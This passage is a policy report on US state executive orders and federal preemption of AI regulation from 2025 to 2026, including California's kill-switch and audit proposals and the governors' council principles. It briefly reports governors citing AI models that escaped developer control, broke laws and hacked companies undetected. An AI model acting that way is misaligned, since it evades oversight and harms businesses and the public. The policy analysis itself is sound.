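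CDT is an advocacy group, and its choice of model orders reflects its priorities. It recommended Pennsylvania's order partly because of a provision that AI policies should not "overly burden end users or agencies". Dwyer linked this provision to the risk that an automated system could exclude the people who most need a benefit. But an agency could also cite it to oppose the safeguards CDT wants, since testing and monitoring add work for agencies.

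Dwyer called risk management the most important recommendation and said states should require agencies to monitor systems before and after deployment. The Center for Democracy & Technology found stronger versions of such requirements in legislation. It cited two bills passed in 2024, New York's SB 7543 and Maryland's SB 818, as examples because they mandate impact assessments and reporting.

In CDT's June 2025 paper *State Leadership in Public Sector AI Governance*, Anex-Ries and Dwyer (2025) argued that decisions about government AI too often stay with technology offices. That criticism fits the task forces NGA had described in 2024, whose usual members were technology, data and privacy officers. Anex-Ries and Dwyer described a chief AI officer much as NGA had, as someone who writes guidance and leads statewide strategy. They also described a chief auditor who independently checks the systems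 agencies use, and civil rights officers who help staff find bias and give the public a way to complain about it.

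## New orders and shared principles under federal pressure (December 2025 to November 2026)

The orders that NGA analyzed in 2024 and 2025 were mostly about how state agencies use AI. Over the next year and a half, the companies that develop AI became a bigger concern. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In September 2026, several governors responded to a series of alarming AI incidents with orders that went well beyond state agencies' use of the technology.

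### The December 2025 order and the White House framework

Trump's order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", called for a national framework that would burden companies as little as possible. *In Summary*, the National Governors Association's short guide to the administration's policy, reports Trump's stated concern that differing state laws could be hard for companies to comply with, interfere with trade between states and hold back innovation. The order directed the attorney general's office to set up an "AI litigation task force" and the Commerce Department to identify state laws to dispute, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). A legal article on Mondaq described the targets as "burdensome" state rules and laws that require companies to build "ideological bias" into AI models.

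A president's executive order, much like a governor's, directs executive agencies but cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Preempting state law, which means displacing it with federal law, normally takes an act of Congress or a rule made under one. Trump therefore also told White House officials to draft recommendations for a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

The order nevertheless affected state legislation before Congress had passed anything. In Virginia, a committee chair named Hayes announced that no AI bill could jeopardize the state's money from BEAD, a federal broadband grant program. At a hearing on 23 February 2026, Hayes listed a health insurance bill among those to postpone for this reason, Cardinal News reported. The bill would have required insurers to show how they use AI to manage claims and barred them from basing decisions on AI alone.

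Five organizations representing state legislatures, state governments generally, cities, mayors and state chief information officers asked Trump to reconsider his executive order. In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, they warned of uncertainty about federal funds and costly litigation, and proposed an intergovernmental working group on AI. NGA did not sign, possibly because its formal positions need two-thirds support and many of its members are Republicans who may not have wanted to criticize the president.

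The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. In *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles*, Kim of the Associated Press listed children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation and the workforce. The National Governors Association counted seven areas because it treated the preemption of state laws as a separate area. Its summary neither endorses the framework nor objects to it.

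Preemption is the part that matters most for governors' orders. The White House proposed that Congress should override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States should not regulate the development of AI at all, and they should not penalize developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. But the framework would preserve several kinds of state authority:

- general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud
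- zoning and decisions on where to put infrastructure
- rules for a state's own use of AI in procurement or public services

Most of the orders NGA had analyzed fall under the last exception, so a governor could still require an AI inventory or train caseworkers, whatever Congress did about companies.

California's next order also stayed mostly within that exception. On 30 March 2026, Governor Newsom gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors would have to attest to and explain their policies. *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "legally modest" but placed it in an intensifying contest between California and the federal government.

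### The orders of September and October 2026

Five governors issued AI orders within three weeks. The governors of California and Virginia signed theirs on the same day and gave similar reasons. Newsom cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia wrote of models that had escaped their developers' control, broken laws and damaged other businesses. Both noted that people in the industry were asking for regulation, and blamed the federal government for not acting.

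| Order | Date | Who has to act | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California N-9-26 | 18 September | Government Operations Agency | 16 November 2026, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027 |
| Virginia Executive Order 22 | 18 September | Office of the Chief Energy Officer and a new AI task force | 120 days for a data center toolkit |
| Illinois 2026-07 | 22 September | A new AI Cabinet | None in the governor's announcement |
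| Oregon 26-26 | 23 September | State chief information officer | 90 days for a proposal |
| Utah's order on AI in state agencies | 6 October | Department of Government Operations and other agencies | None reported |

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) is short and aimed almost entirely at AI developers. By 1 May 2027, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and procedures for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that will review AI models for safety risks. Earlier in September, Governor Newsom had signed a law on certifying these organizations. The agency has until 1 December 2027 to carry out other duties it already has by statute.

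The agency's most urgent task was to send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. Newsom wanted to know whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- Large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, would have verification organizations on site in their labs for periodic audits.
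- Outside organizations would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which a verification organization would keep testing.
- The critical safety incidents that companies must report would include a range of cases in which they lose control of an AI system.

These would be significant requirements, but the order only commissions advice on them. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier. His administration issued an 85-page report in November, which presumably contains these recommendations. Wolffe (2026) reported in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* that in early December Newsom was planning another order to highlight new AI safety bills, so that agencies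 could "hit the ground running".

The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026) covers both data centers and the risks of AI itself. Its data center framework calls for developers and operators to engage openly with communities, protect the environment, pay their share of energy costs, support clean energy, and provide good jobs. The Office of the Chief Energy Officer leads this work, starting with a toolkit for local governments that includes model questions for developers, guidance on judging a project's demand for power and water, and model agreements for community benefits.

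Spanberger did not impose a moratorium on data centers (Beyer, 2026, *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers 'accountable'*). Some of the framework needs action by the General Assembly (Gatz, 2026, *Spanberger Unveils Sweeping Virginia Data Center Rules, AI Task Force*).

Spanberger created a "rapid-response" task force to address the risks that AI companies impose on Virginians. The chief transformation officer, the governor's counsel and the secretary of administration lead it, with support from a new AI Policy Planning Unit. The blogger lowkell (2026), in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"*, quoted these provisions and welcomed the order, but cautioned that it must be carried out effectively. On 23 October, Spanberger issued Executive Directive 6, which calls for a statewide plan to strengthen cybersecurity and to prevent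 and respond to AI-related cyberattacks, according to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026).

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker's AI Cabinet is a task force with an unusually wide range of work. It will write procedures for preventing and responding to AI incidents that could endanger residents, study new incidents as they happen, and plan how to protect public buildings, water systems, schools and information systems from AI-driven threats. *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the governor's announcement, which lists these tasks.

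The cabinet will also assess possible regulation. For example, Illinois could make tax incentives or permits for data centers depend on safety standards, or add such standards to state contracts. It could also adopt strict liability, under which an AI company would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved it had been careless. Pritzker asked for an evaluation of these ideas, as Newsom did with his four, but apparently set no deadline.

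Oregon Governor Tina Kotek used the state's purchasing power. Her order gives the chief information officer 90 days, until 22 December 2026, to propose how to carry it out. The officer must develop criteria for adequate third-party safety reviews, and the state must assess whether a kill switch requirement for frontier models is viable. Kotek will reconsider every three months whether the order is still necessary, according to her announcement in Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026).

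Porter (2026) reported in *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies* that the order covers the frontier models that state government uses. It therefore affects developers only if they want to sell to the state. One state is probably too small a customer to change how a company builds its models, but a standard shared by several states could have more effect.

Utah Governor Spencer Cox's order is the closest to the earlier ones. The Department of Government Operations will lead the use of AI to improve state processes, and two divisions will design AI training for all state agency employees. Other agencies will look for cost-effective uses, including automated services for the public. A person must review decisions that affect someone's rights, a safeguard also recommended to states at NGA's December 2023 webinar. The main new element is a duty to set up safeguards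 against "rogue AI agents". KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* lists this duty together with protection against cyberattacks.

### How the new orders compare with the 2024 pattern

Task forces remain common, but not every new order created one. Virginia and Illinois created new bodies, while California and Oregon gave the work to existing officials. Utah already had a task force on "pro-human" AI. The new bodies also differ in membership from those NGA described in February 2024, which consisted largely of technology, data and privacy officials. The Illinois cabinet, which has to plan for attacks on water systems, will include academic and other outside experts, along with leaders from the state police and the emergency management, public health and utility agencies.

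Many of the deliverables are still advice to the governor, but the advice is now about whether to regulate companies or how to respond when an AI system causes harm. These subjects could fit under NGA's five headings, since "focus areas" can cover almost anything, but NGA's text under those headings doesn't mention data centers, kill switches or safety audits of developers.

Like the earlier orders, these cannot bind developers, and governors worked around this limit in different ways. Newsom set deadlines for carrying out existing laws and asked for ideas for new ones. Pritzker had also signed a law on large developers that summer, which includes annual independent audits. Kotek described her order as a safeguard until the legislature and Congress pass their own standards.

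The orders also differ by party. Newsom, Spanberger, Pritzker and Kotek are Democrats, while Cox, whose order is mostly about the state's own use of AI, is a Republican. But some Republicans were also tough on the industry. Cox and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas were both cracking down on data center development, the Associated Press reported in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (ABC News, 2026).

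States that had acted early were replacing or extending their first orders, so a count of states would miss much of this change. California, Oregon and Virginia were already among the fourteen states that NGA named in April 2025, and only Illinois and Utah would be new to that list. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland said that parts of his 2024 order were "antiquated now", according to ABC News.

The new orders would also fare differently if Congress adopted the White House framework. Utah's order and Oregon's purchasing standards should fall under the exception for a state's own use of AI, and much of Virginia's data center work should fall under the exception for zoning and siting. California's proposed on-site audits and kill switches are the most likely to conflict with the framework, because they would regulate how companies develop AI. Strict liability in Illinois could also conflict with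 it if developers had to pay for other people's illegal use of their models.

### NGA's working group and roadmap

NGA's main AI project for 2026 began months before these orders and focused instead on AI and the future of work. In January, the NGA Center started a working group with McKinsey and the nonprofit Center for Civic Futures. Advisors to governors from more than 20 states met regularly to write a roadmap, which NGA planned to release in November, according to the National Governors Association's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Timothy Blute, by then NGA's chief policy officer, noted that 2026 had 39 elections for governor and expected AI's effect on jobs to be among the winners' biggest challenges.

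The National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* lists four planned parts of the roadmap: a description of AI trends, a survey of state and federal policy, options and possible principles for governors, and ways to prepare the state's own workforce and organization for AI. The survey could well include some executive orders, such as those that require training. But its planned subject was policy on AI and work, so it would not necessarily cover frontier models or incident response.

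It is unclear whether the roadmap came out on time. That summer, the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*, which announced a related project, still listed the roadmap for release in November. The project will look for ways to encourage companies to retrain workers and move them into new jobs, and NGA will present the findings at its February 2027 meeting. Mid-November would have been a good time to release the roadmap, because NGA was then holding its forum for newly elected governors in Park City, Utah (National Governors Association, *ICYMI*, 2026).

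### The governors' council and its principles

On 1 October, Moore, who chaired the NGA in 2026, announced a bipartisan group of governors on AI. Two days earlier, the White House had unveiled an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord includes internal and external reviews and is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Moore told the Associated Press that the accord did not make the governors' work unnecessary.

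The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, lead it with two Republicans, Cox and Mike Braun of Indiana. The name resembles the language of the White House's March framework, which has a section about "Ensuring American AI Dominance". That similarity may have made it easier for Republican governors to join.

On 22 November, NGA published the council's principles. NGA's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says they are meant to help states build a shared approach, make state rules more consistent and inform the new Congress. NGA took a more active role than in December 2023, when it published a speaker's advice without adopting it. Even so, the principles may not be a formal NGA position under the two-thirds rule.

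The division of roles depends on whether a rule concerns the development of AI or its use. The federal government would deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would keep the flexibility to protect their residents and to govern how people and organizations use AI within the states' own responsibilities. That is how Stanciuc (2026), in *'Humans must stay in control'*, summarized the principles, which also cover these points:

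- Policies should advance innovation and protect the public, and workers who face disruption should get help.
- Safeguards should match credible risks, based on evidence, and governments should review them regularly.
- Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other, favor large companies or keep small ones out of the market.

The governors and the White House agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both would leave policy on AI development mainly to the federal government, but they disagree about what it should do. According to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cited, the governors want independent safety reviews of advanced models and want developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. The White House framework recommends against creating a new federal body to make AI rules and relies on existing regulators and industry standards.

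State rules on the use of AI could cause a second dispute. The White House would not let states "unduly burden" lawful uses, and a governor and a federal official could easily disagree about whether the Virginia insurance bill does that. The council's four leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards.

The principles are also hard to reconcile with California's September order. On-site audits and kill switches concern the development of AI, which the council would leave largely to the federal government. Newsom might not object to that, since he justified his order by citing the lack of federal action. But if Congress preempted state laws on development without creating the safety reviews that the governors want, California would lose its existing requirements for developers without comparable federal ones to replace them.
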